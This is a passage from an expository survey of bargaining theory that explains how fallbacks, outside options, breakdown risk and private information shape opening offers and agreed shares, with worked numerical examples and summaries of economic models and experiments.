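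Nash narrowed the possibilities by making the parties slightly unsure which demands are compatible. As Binmore and colleagues set out the argument, party 1 then chooses *u*₁ to maximise

*p* · *u*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *d*₁,

where *p* is the probability that the two demands are compatible. This is the expected utility of a single offer, with *p* in place of the acceptance probability. Party 2 solves the same problem with its own utility and disagreement payoff.

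When two parties divide a pie, *p* depends only on the total of their demands, so asking for a little more reduces *p* by the same amount whichever party does it. The party with more to gain over its fallback therefore has more to lose by asking for more. Both parties will want to keep their demands unchanged only if they stand to gain the same amount.

Suppose the demands are certain to be compatible if their total *s* is at most 0.9, and compatible with probability 1 − [(*s* − 0.9)/0.1]² if *s* is between 0.9 and 1. If party 1 has a fallback of 0.2, the parties demand about 0.557 and 0.357, and the chance of failure is about 2 per cent. As the uncertainty shrinks, the demands approach 0.6 and 0.4 and the chance of failure approaches zero. Each party makes the same calculation as a lone proposer, but they almost always agree because each knows almost exactly what the other will accept.

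Raiffa and the mathematician Duncan Luce accepted the mathematics of Nash's argument but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, quote this doubt and object more specifically, showing that every nonsymmetric Nash solution passes a similar test if the uncertainty is introduced differently. In their version, though, the same pair of excessive demands reduces the two parties' expected payoffs by different proportions. If both parties assign the same probability to the same event, as Nash assumed, still only the symmetric solution passes.

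### Choosing the disagreement point

Nash's 1953 paper also let the parties influence the disagreement point. Before making their demands, they each commit to a threat, an action they will take if the demands turn out to be incompatible. For a pie and risk-neutral parties, party 1's share is

(1 + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2,

so it can gain by making disagreement worse for party 2, even at some cost to itself. Suppose the disagreement point would be (0.2, 0) if the parties simply walked away, which gives party 1 a share of 0.6. A reprisal that left party 1 with 0.1 and party 2 with −0.3 would raise party 1's share to 0.7. A lone proposer facing fixed acceptance probabilities would only lose by making its own fallback worse.

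Binmore and colleagues call the choice of threats strictly competitive because one party's gain is the other's loss. It may have several equilibria, but they all lead to the same agreement.

The argument requires party 1 to commit itself to the reprisal in advance. If the talks failed, party 1 would rather walk away with 0.2 than carry out a reprisal that left it with 0.1, so without the commitment party 2 has no reason to fear the reprisal. Binmore and colleagues stress this requirement and cite the economist Thomas Schelling's examples of how hard such commitments are to make. An ordinary fallback needs no commitment, because a worker whose talks with a new employer fail will want to keep their current job anyway.

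### Toughness and breakdown

In Nash's theory, the risk of failure is either absent or vanishingly small. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, models bargaining in which a real risk of failure remains. Two players choose levels of toughness, *t*₁ and *t*₂. In his first example, talks break down with probability (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/12, in which case both players get nothing. Otherwise player 1 gets *t*₁/(*t*₁ + *t*₂) of the pie and player 2 gets the rest.

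In equilibrium, both players choose a toughness of 3. They split the pie equally if they agree, but half of all negotiations break down, so each player expects only a quarter of the pie. The split is equal because a player with the larger share would lose more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough. Other versions of the model produce the same equal split with an arbitrarily small risk of breakdown.

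Risk aversion also reduces a player's share in Rasmusen's model. When player 1 is clearly risk-averse and player 2 is almost risk-neutral, player 1 gets 44 per cent. Rasmusen notes that the parties in Nash's 1950 theory face no actual risk, so only the shape of the utility curve affects the division. In his own model, talks can break down, so the more cautious player is less tough.

Rasmusen gives neither player a fallback, but adding one is simple. If a breakdown leaves player 1 with *r* instead of nothing, the conditions for equilibrium in his first example become

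*t*₂/(*t*₁ + *t*₂)² = (1 − *r*)/12 and *t*₁/(*t*₁ + *t*₂)² = 1/12.

Player 1's share is then 1/(2 − *r*), which in this example also equals the chance of breakdown. With a fallback of 0.2, player 1's toughness rises from 3 to 3.70 and player 2's falls slightly, to 2.96. Player 1's share and the chance of breakdown both rise from 50 to 56 per cent. The player with the fallback gets better terms when there is an agreement, as Nash's party 1 does, but reaches agreement less often, as the lone proposer does.

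## Outside options when either side can leave

In Nash's theory, another buyer's firm bid of £55,000 would raise the price of Aruna's house from £60,000 to £62,500 if it were her disagreement payoff. But suppose Mohan knows about the bid and keeps offering £60,000. Aruna would get £5,000 less by selling to the other buyer, so Mohan has little reason to expect that she will. To work out whether the bid should raise the price, economists model the negotiation itself, including the rules for who may leave and when.

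### Rubinstein's game

In Rubinstein's version of the alternating offers protocol, two parties divide a pie of size 1 and there is no last round. A share received one round later is worth only a fraction δ of the same share now. Each party knows everything about the other and expects it to act in its own best interest from any point in the game onwards. Game theorists call an outcome that meets this condition a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The condition excludes threats that a party wouldn't want to carry out when the time came.

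Let *x* be the share that a party gets when it is its turn to propose. A party that refuses an offer becomes the proposer in the next round and gets *x* then, which is worth δ*x* now. The current proposer must therefore offer δ*x* and can keep the rest, so

*x* = 1 − δ*x*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + δ).

If δ is 0.9, the first proposer asks for 0.526 and the other party accepts the remaining 0.474 at once. The advantage of going first shrinks as the parties become more patient, and when δ is close to 1 each gets about half.

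This calculation assumes that a proposer always gets the same share. *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Shaked and Sutton, 1984) introduced a short proof of this. Let *M* be the most and *m* the least that a proposer can get in any equilibrium. A responder who refuses can expect between δ*m* and δ*M*, so *M* is at most 1 − δ*m* and *m* is at least 1 − δ*M*. Therefore *M* − *m* is at most δ(*M* − *m*). Since δ is less than 1, *M* and *m* must be equal.

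A game with a distant deadline has nearly the same solution. If δ is 0.9 and both parties get nothing at the deadline, the first proposer's share is 1 with one round, 0.1 with two, 0.91 with three and 0.18 with four. The swings shrink as rounds are added, and the share approaches 0.526.

### The outside option principle

Now suppose a party can also respond to an offer by leaving for good. Party 1 proposes first, and party 2 has an outside option worth *e*, measured as a share of the pie remaining when it leaves. Without the option, party 2 would get δ/(1 + δ). If *e* is less than that, party 2 would rather stay, so party 1 doesn't need to improve its offer.

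If *e* is more than δ/(1 + δ), party 1 has to match it and keeps 1 − *e*. Party 2 could still refuse and make a counteroffer. It would then have to leave party 1 a share of δ(1 − *e*), so waiting would be worth

δ · [1 − δ(1 − *e*)]

to party 2 today. This is less than *e* whenever *e* is above δ/(1 + δ), so party 2 accepts the matching offer. With δ at 0.9, an option worth 0.4 changes nothing, while an option worth 0.6 cuts party 1's share from 0.526 to 0.4.

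This result is the outside option principle. An outside option changes the agreement only if it is worth more than the share its holder would get without it, because a threat to leave for less is not credible. Suppose party 2 has an option worth 0.2 and threatens to leave unless it gets 0.6. If party 1 offers 0.474 anyway, party 2 does better by accepting than by leaving for 0.2.

Muthoo gives the example of an employee who earns £65,001 and threatens to quit for a job that pays £65,000. The employer can safely refuse a raise. Likewise, even a firm bid of £59,000 would not help Aruna, the seller, if Mohan, the buyer, would have paid £60,000 without it. If the bid were £65,000, Mohan would have to beat it, but only by a penny.

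The table compares the two predictions for patient parties when only one of them has a fallback.

| Value of the fallback | Holder's share under the outside option principle | Holder's share if the fallback is a threat point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A threat point adds half of its value to the holder's share, however small it is, whereas an outside option adds nothing until it reaches 0.5, after which the holder keeps all of any improvement. A party with an outside option of 0.2 might therefore gain nothing by improving it slightly, while a party with one of 0.6 gains twice as much from an improvement as Nash's theory predicts. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the two predictions in the laboratory in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), and their results favoured the outside option principle.

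### When the first proposer has the option

The effect on the opening offer is clearest when the party making it, party 1, also has the outside option. In the game described in Binmore and colleagues' survey, a party may leave only immediately after refusing an offer, and outside options lose value at the same rate as the pie. Party 1 therefore can't use its option until it has refused a counteroffer from party 2.

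Suppose party 1's option is worth *e* and party 2 has none. If *e* is above δ/(1 + δ), party 2 would have to offer *e* in the second round and could keep 1 − *e*. That prospect is worth δ(1 − *e*) to party 2 today, so party 1 can open by demanding

1 − δ(1 − *e*).

With δ at 0.9, an outside option of 0.25 leaves party 1's first demand at 0.526. An outside option of 0.75 raises the demand to 0.775, slightly more than the option, because party 2 gives something up to avoid a round of delay.

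Party 2 accepts either demand at once, so with full information a better fallback can make an opening offer bolder without making it riskier. By contrast, a better fallback leads to a riskier offer from a lone proposer who thinks the opponent's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Raising the fallback from 0.25 to 0.75 raises this proposer's best demand from 0.625 to 0.875 and lowers the chance of acceptance from 37.5 to 12.5 per cent.

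### Delay or breakdown

Whether a fallback acts as the disagreement point depends on why the parties want to reach agreement. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares a model in which delay is costly with one in which the talks might break down. As the cost of delay or the risk of breakdown becomes negligible, the agreement in each model approaches Nash's solution, but the appropriate disagreement point differs between the two.

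When the only pressure to agree comes from delay, the disagreement point is what the parties would get by bargaining forever, which is nothing in Rubinstein's game. A party's outside option only sets a minimum for its share, since the party can always choose to keep bargaining instead.

In the breakdown model, the parties don't mind waiting, but after every refusal there is a chance *p* that the talks end against their wishes. Party 1 then receives *b*₁ and party 2 receives *b*₂. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides, derives party 1's first demand when both parties are risk-neutral:

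[1 − *b*₂ + (1 − *p*) · *b*₁] / (2 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.1 and both breakdown payoffs are zero, the demand is 0.526, the same as when δ was 0.9, because a 90 per cent chance that the talks continue has the same effect as a pie that keeps 90 per cent of its value. But the models' results differ once party 1 has a fallback.

| Party 1's fallback | First demand if it is an outside option | First demand if party 1 gets it after a breakdown |
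|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| 0.2 | 0.526 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.526 | 0.645 |
| 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.882 |

As Osborne explains, a party with a better breakdown payoff always loses less by refusing an offer. Party 1 doesn't have to threaten to take its fallback, because a breakdown may force it to. As *p* approaches zero, the parties split the difference, so a fallback of 0.2 gives party 1 a share of 0.6.

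In Muthoo's example of a breakdown, the housing market may pick up while Aruna and Mohan are negotiating. If it does, they can no longer gain by trading with each other, but Aruna makes £3,000 by selling elsewhere and Mohan gains £7,000 by buying elsewhere. The price they agree on today must therefore be between £53,000 and £63,000, and an equal split gives £58,000. If Aruna would make £8,000 instead, the range starts at £58,000 and the equal split is £60,500. The price rises by half the increase in her breakdown payoff, even though selling to Mohan is still the better deal.

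Another of Muthoo's examples is a thief who has stolen a million dollars and is negotiating a bribe with a corrupt policeman. If the two lose only from delay, the bribe is half a million dollars, whatever the penalty for theft. The policeman would gain nothing by reporting the thief, so the thief can ignore any threat to do so.

The penalty does matter if an honest policeman might turn up at any moment. Suppose the thief would then have to return the money and pay a fine of $400,000. If both men are patient and risk-neutral, and this risk is their only reason to hurry, the thief pays a bribe of $700,000. He keeps $300,000, which leaves him $700,000 better off than if the honest policeman had arrived, so both men gain equally.

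In most negotiations, delay is costly and there is also some risk of a breakdown. Binmore and colleagues give a rule for this case when the rounds are very short. If λ is the rate at which breakdowns occur and ρ is a party's discount rate, its disagreement payoff is

λ*b* / (λ + ρ).

A party's disagreement payoff is the present value of what it would get on average if it kept disagreeing until the talks broke down. Suppose party 1 would get 0.2 after a breakdown, party 2 would get nothing, and they are equally impatient. If the breakdown rate λ equals the discount rate ρ, party 1's disagreement payoff is 0.1 and its share is 0.55. Its share approaches 0.6 when breakdown is the main concern and 0.5 when delay is.

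A fallback that a party can take voluntarily must still be worth more than this share to matter as an outside option. While Mohan is willing to buy, Aruna's firm bid is an outside option, because she can take it only by turning him down. But if he might lose his mortgage at any moment, the bid is also her breakdown payoff, and it can raise the price even though it is below £60,000.

### Payoffs while the talks go on

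An inside option also belongs in the disagreement point, because its holder receives it for as long as the parties fail to agree. Suppose party 1 gets 0.02 in every round of disagreement and δ is 0.9. If the talks never ended, these payments would be worth 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 in total. The equations are the same as in the breakdown model with a fallback of 0.2, so party 1's first demand is 0.621 instead of 0.526. If the rounds become shorter while the total stays at 0.2, party 1's share approaches 0.6.

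In wage bargaining during a strike, the payoffs that belong in Nash's formula are those the union and the firm receive while the strike lasts. Binmore and colleagues note that economists commonly use the parties' exit payoffs instead, such as the wage in another job. This overstates the effect of the other job if disagreement harms the parties mainly through delay. Strike pay can improve the union's terms even when it is much lower than any wage under discussion.

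A large outside option can make inside options irrelevant. In Muthoo's example, a wife suffers less than her husband when they quarrel, and so gets a better deal within the marriage. But if divorce becomes attractive enough to the husband, his outside option alone determines the division.

When two patient parties divide a pie worth 1, an inside option worth 0.2 gives its holder 0.6 and the other party 0.4. If the other party then gains an outside option worth 0.55, it gets 0.55 and the first gets 0.45, whatever the inside option is worth. If both have outside options that add up to more than the pie, they do better by separating.

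### A reservation value paid at a deadline

The outside option principle doesn't apply to a reservation value that an agent receives when the rounds run out, as in Florijn and colleagues' model, because the agent doesn't have to choose it. Once the opponent refuses the last offer, both parties receive their reservation values, even if both would rather keep negotiating.

Suppose the parties know each other's reservation values, *r*₁ and *r*₂, and neither loses anything by waiting. If party 1 makes the last offer, party 2 can get *r*₂ by refusing it, so party 1 offers *r*₂ and keeps 1 − *r*₂. Neither party will accept less in an earlier round than it can get by waiting, so the split is the same whichever round they agree in.

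A reservation value of 0.2 therefore raises party 2's share from 0 to 0.2, although an outside option of 0.2 would have no effect in Rubinstein's game. Osborne's one-round example has the same solution, because a responder who can't make a counteroffer has nothing better to wait for. Party 1's reservation value makes no difference, as long as there is still something to gain from a deal.

If a fair coin toss decides who makes the last offer, party 1 can expect

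½ · (1 − *r*₂) + ½ · *r*₁ = (1 + *r*₁ − *r*₂)/2.

This is its share in Nash's solution when the disagreement point is (*r*₁, *r*₂). If *r*₁ is 0.2 and *r*₂ is 0, the share is 0.6. A reservation value received at a deadline is therefore a disagreement payoff rather than an outside option, though the order of the offers affects who benefits from it.

If delay reduces the value of a deal, a fallback available only at the deadline has less effect the later the deadline is. Suppose the pie and the reservation values lose a tenth of their value every round. In a ten-round negotiation, adding 0.1 to the reservation value of the party that answers the last offer gives that party only 0.1 · 0.9⁹, or about 0.04, more at the start. As the number of rounds grows, the solution approaches that of Rubinstein's game. If the parties can leave early and take their fallbacks, the fallbacks become outside options.

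How a fallback is classified matters only when the opponent knows about it. If only one side makes offers and its fallback is secret, that side needs to know only what it would get if its offer were refused, not why.

### Leaving after one's own offer

The outside option principle gives a single prediction if only responders may leave. The proposer then always has a last chance to keep the responder from leaving by matching its outside option. Binmore and colleagues consider this a good description of face-to-face bargaining. They contrast it with markets in which people make binding deals quickly by telephone, where a proposer can threaten to hang up if the offer is refused.

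Avner Shaked studied a game of this second kind. Cunyat (1998), in *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options*, describes a version in which only party 2 has an option, and it can leave only after party 1 has refused its offer. With δ at 0.9, the results are as follows:

- If the option is worth less than 0.426, it has no effect and party 2 gets 0.474.
- If the option is worth more than 0.81, party 2 gets 0.9.
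- If the option is worth something in between, there are many equilibria. An option of 0.5, for example, is consistent with any share for party 2 from 0.556 to 0.9.

The middle range has many equilibria because a threat to leave can be self-fulfilling. If party 1 believes the threat, it will accept any offer party 2 makes in the second round, so it gives party 2 a share of 0.9 in the first round to avoid the delay. Party 2 would have reason to carry out the threat if both parties expected backing down to weaken its later position. But if neither party believes the threat, party 2 has no reason to leave, so their disbelief is also self-fulfilling. A very small option still has no effect, consistent with the principle, but a larger one no longer determines the price.

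The principle fails if both parties may leave after any refusal. *Rubinstein bargaining with two-sided outside options* (Ponsatí and Sákovics, 1998) shows that there are infinitely many equilibria, some with long delays, even if leaving is worth nothing to either party. When δ is 0.9, the first proposer's share can be anything from 0.1 to 1.

A party can rationally leave even when its outside option is worth nothing. If party 1 expects party 2 to make a final offer of zero in the next round, party 1 loses nothing by leaving now, so its own offer can be final too. When both options are worth 0.2, the first proposer's possible share narrows to between 0.28 and 0.8. The equilibrium is unique only if one of the options is large enough. In that case, the first proposer offers the other party exactly what that party's option is worth and keeps the rest.

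*On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* models pay negotiations in which an employee has found a better-paid job and may quit after either side refuses a proposal. If both sides are patient, any wage from the outside offer up to the whole surplus can be an equilibrium, whereas the outside option principle would predict a wage equal to the outside offer.

The timing of the option also matters when only responders may leave. Cunyat describes a model by Santiago Rubio in which the option's value changes from round to round. Suppose δ is 0.9 and party 2's option is worth 0.8 of the remaining pie in the third round but nothing in any other round.

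In the third round, party 1 would have to offer 0.8 and could keep 0.2. Party 2 could therefore offer only 0.18 in the second round and keep 0.82. To reach agreement in the first round, party 1 must offer 0.9 · 0.82 = 0.738, compared with 0.474 if party 2 never had an option. An option can thus improve its holder's terms before the holder can use it.

If chance determines when the parties can leave, they may not agree at once. Ponsati and Sákovics (2001), in *Randomly available outside options in bargaining*, find many equilibria when the options have intermediate values. When the options are very valuable, the parties may put off an agreement because they hope to leave for something better.

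### When the outside option is another negotiation

Most rival buyers will haggle too, so treating an outside option as a firm bid is a convenient simplification. In Shaked and Sutton's 1984 model, an employer can switch between its own workers and unemployed outsiders, subject to some frictions, and must bargain with whichever worker it faces. The value of its outside option therefore depends on how the next negotiation would go.

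Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, analyse a seller who has one item and two possible buyers. In each round, the seller chooses a buyer to approach, and a coin toss decides whether the seller or that buyer names a price. Everyone knows how much the item is worth to each buyer. Suppose Aruna is the seller, Mohan will pay up to £70,000, and the second buyer, whose price is now negotiable, will pay up to £65,000.

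If the parties are very patient and nobody's behaviour depends on earlier rounds, the principle predicts that Mohan will get the house for £65,000. Aruna would almost always approach Mohan, but a very small chance that she will sell to the other buyer is enough to push the price up. If the second buyer would pay no more than £55,000, the price would be £60,000. If the £65,000 were instead what Aruna would receive after a random breakdown, splitting the difference would give a price of £67,500.

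The range of possible prices is much wider when behaviour can depend on the past. Abreu and Manea prove that any price from £60,000 to £70,000 can then be an equilibrium. The price can be as low as £60,000 if, whenever talks with a buyer fail, Aruna almost always goes back to the same buyer in the next round. Mohan then has little reason to fear that he will lose the house if he refuses an offer, so the second buyer's interest doesn't help her.

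A price above £65,000 is possible if Mohan expects a refusal to cause delay. Suppose he expects that, if he refuses, Aruna will spend three rounds in fruitless talks with the other buyer before she returns to him. He would pay about £66,000 to avoid that wait, or about £68,200 to avoid a wait of nine rounds. Aruna has a reason to go through with the delay because both buyers would take an early return to Mohan as a sign that she will settle for less.

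Two restrictions together restore the principle's prediction as the parties become very patient. First, failed talks with one buyer may not raise the odds that the seller will trade with that buyer rather than the other by more than a fixed factor. This excludes the extreme loyalty that leads to low prices. Second, the seller may not approach a buyer in the hope that the talks will fail, which excludes the delays that lead to high prices. Abreu and Manea find both restrictions plausible but leave researchers to decide which suit a given market.

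The range is narrower if the seller is matched with a buyer at random in each round. If the second buyer would pay up to £65,000, the price can't fall below £62,500, and Abreu and Manea construct equilibria with a price of about £64,300. If the second buyer would pay no more than £55,000, the price is always £60,000.

When a seller has enough goods for every buyer, the buyers don't have to compete, so the seller has no rival buyer to fall back on. *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers* (Abreu and Manea, 2024) shows that such a seller may gain by committing to leave one buyer out. Within a general class of such commitments, the best one excludes a single buyer but leaves open which one.

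## Opponents who learn, wait or have fallbacks of their own

The plans for several offers assumed that a refusal reveals nothing, and the models of outside options assumed that each party knows what the other will accept. Most negotiations fall between the two. A seller doesn't know a buyer's limit but learns about it from his answers, and he may take this into account when he answers. In that case, a better fallback doesn't always justify a more demanding first offer.

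### What a refusal reveals

The example in *Retail Pricing, the Time Distribution of Transactions, and Clearance Sales* (Lazear, 1984) is a department store with a one-of-a-kind gown to sell. The store thinks its customers all have the same limit, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the gown doesn't sell in the first period, the store learns that the limit is below the first price and can set a new price for the second.

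The same reasoning works for a negotiator who makes *n* demands to one opponent. Suppose the opponent has a fixed limit, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and accepts the first demand within it. The agent makes demands *x*₁ > *x*₂ > … > *x*ₙ and receives *r* if the opponent refuses them all. It gets *x*₂, for example, if the limit lies between *x*₂ and *x*₁. Its expected utility is

*x*₁ · (1 − *x*₁) + *x*₂ · (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + … + *x*ₙ · (*x*ₙ₋₁ − *x*ₙ) + *r* · *x*ₙ.

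Now raise one demand, *x*ᵢ, by a tiny amount. The agent gains that amount if the limit lies between *x*ᵢ and *x*ᵢ₋₁. But if the limit is right at *x*ᵢ, the opponent now refuses, and the agent gets the next demand instead, or *r* if there is no next demand. In the best plan the gain and the loss balance, so

*x*ᵢ₋₁ − *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ₊₁,

with 1 in place of *x*₀ and *r* in place of *x*ₙ₊₁. The demands are therefore evenly spaced between 1 and *r*:

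*x*ᵢ = 1 − *i* · (1 − *r*)/(*n* + 1).

Against an opponent with a fixed limit, an agent with two demands and no fallback should ask for 2/3 and then 1/3, which are Lazear's prices for the gown. This plan is worth 0.333. For uninformative refusals, Baarslag and colleagues derive a plan of asking for 0.625 and then 0.5, which is worth 0.391 in that setting. Against a fixed limit it is worth only 0.297, because the second demand succeeds only if the limit lies between 0.5 and 0.625. Nearly all of the loss comes from that second demand, since an agent that opened with 0.625 and then asked for half of that would expect 0.332.

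| Number of demands | Opening if *r* = 0 | Opening if *r* = 0.2 | Last demand if *r* = 0 | Last demand if *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.733 | 0.333 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.927 | 0.091 | 0.273 |

A better fallback still calls for a higher opening demand, which rises by 1/(*n* + 1) of any improvement in *r*, while the last demand rises by *n*/(*n* + 1). With three demands, the opening demand rises by 25 per cent of the improvement, compared with about 16 per cent when a refusal gives no information about the opponent. The effect is larger here because an opponent who has refused one demand is more likely to refuse the next, so the agent is more likely to end up with its fallback.

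Some customers in Lazear's store are only browsing and would refuse any price. Let π be the chance that everyone who looked at the gown in a given period was only browsing. Lazear's solution then simplifies to a first price of (2 − π)/(3 − π) and a second price of 1/(3 − π). If π is one half, the prices are 0.6 and 0.4. They are closer together than the prices of 2/3 and 1/3 when π is zero, because the store learns less from failing to sell. For the same reason, Lazear expects the price of a mansion to fall more slowly than that of a flat in a large block. Few people view mansions, so two months without a sale is weak evidence that the price is too high.

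### Buyers who wait for a lower price

A customer who sees the gown at 2/3 and expects it to cost 1/3 later may prefer to wait, but somebody else may buy it first. By Lazear's calculation, if ten customers would be equally likely to get it at the lower price, only those with a limit below about 0.70 should wait. If there are only two, both should wait whatever their limits.

When every buyer waits, the seller learns nothing from a refusal, and her best price goes back to 1/2. With a fallback it is (1 + *r*)/2, as for a single offer. Extra rounds are therefore worthless to a seller facing a patient buyer who knows the deadline, but her fallback still raises her best price as much as it would with a single offer.

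Without a deadline, the seller does worse. *Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining* (Chang, Kim and Lim, 2026) gives an example in which a seller who has no use for a good makes all the offers, and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 400. If she could commit permanently to one price, she would ask 200 and expect to earn about 114. But the buyer knows that she will want to lower the price once he has refused 200.

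Suppose a deal loses a fifth of its value with every round of delay. In equilibrium, the seller asks for about 122 in the first round, then 86, 62, 51 and 50. A buyer with a value of 200 would gain 78 by accepting the first price, but waiting one round for the second is worth 0.8 · (200 − 86), or about 91. Only buyers with values above about 262 accept at once. Buyers with high values always buy first because they lose the most from delay, so after each refusal the seller lowers its estimate of the buyer's value and cuts the price again.

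| Share of value left after each round | Seller's first price | Seller's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Any, if she can commit to a price | 200 | 114 |
| 0.65 | 169 | 87 |
| 0.80 | 122 | 76 |
| 0.95 | 81 | 59 |

As a deal loses less of its value with each round of delay, the first price approaches 50, the lowest reservation value of any buyer. This is the Coase conjecture, which the economist Ronald Coase proposed in 1972 for a monopolist selling a durable good. The value of commitment is the difference in profit between the first row and the others, which is a third of the profit when a deal keeps 80 per cent of its value per round.

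In this setting, the seller's own fallback has almost no effect on the opening price until it exceeds the lowest value a buyer might have. Beyond that point, the price rises one for one with it. Suppose she gets some benefit from the good for as long as she keeps it. Whether that benefit is worth 0 or 40 to her in total, the opening price approaches 50 as the loss from delay shrinks toward zero. If it is worth 100, buyers who value the good at less than that no longer matter, and the price approaches 100. Even then, every buyer with whom a deal is worthwhile accepts almost immediately, so the higher opening price is not a gamble.

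### When the buyer can go elsewhere

Board and Pycia (2014), in *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture*, give the buyer an outside option and obtain the opposite result. The seller charges the monopoly price in every period, as if she had committed to it.

To see why, suppose every buyer in the example has an outside option of 50, so that a buyer with value *v* will pay at most *v* − 50. The seller never asks for less than the lowest remaining buyer would pay. That buyer can therefore gain at most 50 by staying, and 50 a round later is worth only 40 now, so he leaves at once. The buyer with the next-lowest value is then in the same position and should leave too. The same reasoning applies to each higher value in turn, so every buyer either accepts the current price or leaves. Nobody waits for a price cut, so the seller has no reason to make one.

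She should ask 175. Buyers with values of at least 225 will accept, giving her an expected profit of 87.5. Without the buyer's option, she would have opened at 122 and expected a profit of 76. Any positive option has this effect, however small. Increasing its value then lowers the price, because buyers will pay less. With an option of 60, the price is 170.

The seller's own fallback also affects her price again. If keeping the good is worth *r* to her and the buyer's option is worth 50, her best price is (350 + *r*)/2. Increasing *r* from 0 to 40 raises the price from 175 to 195 and lowers the chance of a sale from 50 to 44 per cent, the same effect as for a single offer.

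Chang and colleagues tested the two predictions with students in Hong Kong. Sellers made all the offers, buyers had values between 50 and 400, and the talks had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each refusal. Buyers had either no outside option or one worth 50 or 60.

| | No outside option | Outside option of 50 or 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted first price | 122 | 175 or 170 |
| Average first price | 237 | 202 |
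| Predicted profit | 76 | 87.5 or 82.5 |
| Average profit | 78 | 63 |

When buyers had an outside option, sellers asked for less and earned less, whereas the theory predicted that they would ask for more and earn more. Buyers with low values often took the option in the first round, as predicted. But about half of the buyers who would have done better to leave than to accept the first price rejected the price and kept bargaining, as did 42 per cent of those who would have done better to accept it.

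In theory, a seller whose first price was refused would cut it by no more than 12.5 or 15, but the trend in the data implies an average cut of about 43 after a first price of 200. A buyer who was nearly indifferent between the first price and the outside option could therefore expect to gain by refusing both and waiting for a lower price.

Another group of sellers could make only one offer to buyers with an outside option of 50. Their average price was 167, which does not differ significantly from the best price of 175. Buyers in that group almost always accepted prices that left them better off than the option and rejected the others. The predictions failed only when another round was possible, because sellers did not hold their prices and buyers did not expect them to.

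An option of 50 also reduces what every buyer will pay by 50, which muddies the comparison somewhat. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this, but the predicted profit is higher with the option even after allowing for it. The experiment gave sellers no fallback, so it bears on whether they can hold a bold price, not on whether a fallback should make them ask for such a price.

The prediction is also fragile in theory. Fanning (2022), in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, points out that it depends on the buyer never making an offer, so the lowest remaining buyer has no reason to stay. In Fanning's model the buyer can also make offers, and there is a tiny chance that either party will insist on a fixed price for ever. If the possible values and fixed prices are closely spaced, the seller can get no more than the lowest outside option or half of the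 lowest value, whichever is larger. In the example with an option of 50, that limits the price to about 50, far below 175.

Fanning also describes a 2010 result by William Fuchs and Andrzej Skrzypacz on the seller's fallback. If a second buyer may arrive to compete with the first, the seller's profit falls to what she would get by waiting for that arrival. She gains nothing from the first buyer's private information, but better prospects of a second buyer still improve her terms.

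Prices in real markets do not follow the Coase conjecture closely. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026), e-book prices start well above marginal cost and don't fall steadily, and sales continue over many periods. The tests it describes leave two explanations. Publishers may be able to commit to not cutting prices, or readers may have outside options of the kind that Board and Pycia describe. Either would restore the effect that a seller's fallback has when the seller makes a single offer.

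### A fallback that hurts its owner

A seller's own outside option can harm her, even though a buyer's option can help her. *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Wickelgren, 2009) studies a seller who can end the talks and sell on the spot market. A buyer with a low value would normally prove it by delaying his answer, since he loses less by waiting than a buyer with a high value would. The seller's option limits how long he can delay.

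Suppose, for example, that the good is worth either 100 or 60 to the buyer, and that once the seller learns which, the price is half that value, so 50 or 30. A high-value buyer gains 50 by accepting the high price at once. If he waits and is taken for a low-value buyer, he gains 70, but later. Accepting at once is better for him only if the delay cuts the value of a deal to less than 5/7, or about 71 per cent, of what it would be now.

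Without a fallback, the seller will wait through such a delay. Now suppose she can sell on the spot market for 25. This is less than either price, so by the outside option principle it would not affect the terms if she knew the buyer's value. But a price of 30 after the delay is worth only about 21 to her now, so she would leave if she took the delay as proof of a low value. She would wait only until the deal had shrunk to 83 per cent of its value. A high-value buyer gains about 58 by waiting that long and only 50 by accepting.

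High-value buyers therefore can't all accept immediately in equilibrium, and Wickelgren finds that an outside option, which usually helps a seller, leaves her with a lower payoff than she would get without one. The option also makes it riskier to keep the same opening price, because buyers who would have accepted it immediately now sometimes hold out.

### Private limits on both sides

In the models so far, only one party has had a private limit. Chatterjee and Samuelson let both have one. The seller's cost *c*, which is what she gives up by selling, and the buyer's value *v* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both submit sealed offers at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two offers. Otherwise they don't trade.

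There are infinitely many equilibria, but only one in which both offers follow straight lines:

seller's ask = 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and buyer's bid = 2*v*/3 + 1/12.

The seller's half is easy to check. If the buyer follows his line, his bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 1/12 to 3/4. Suppose the seller raises her ask *s* by a tiny amount. If they still trade, the price rises by half of that amount. If the bid was right at her ask, she loses the sale and its margin, *s* − *c*. These effects balance when

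½ · (3/4 − *s*) = *s* − *c*,

which gives *s* = 2*c*/3 + 1/4. When her cost is above 3/4, no bid can cover it and she doesn't trade.

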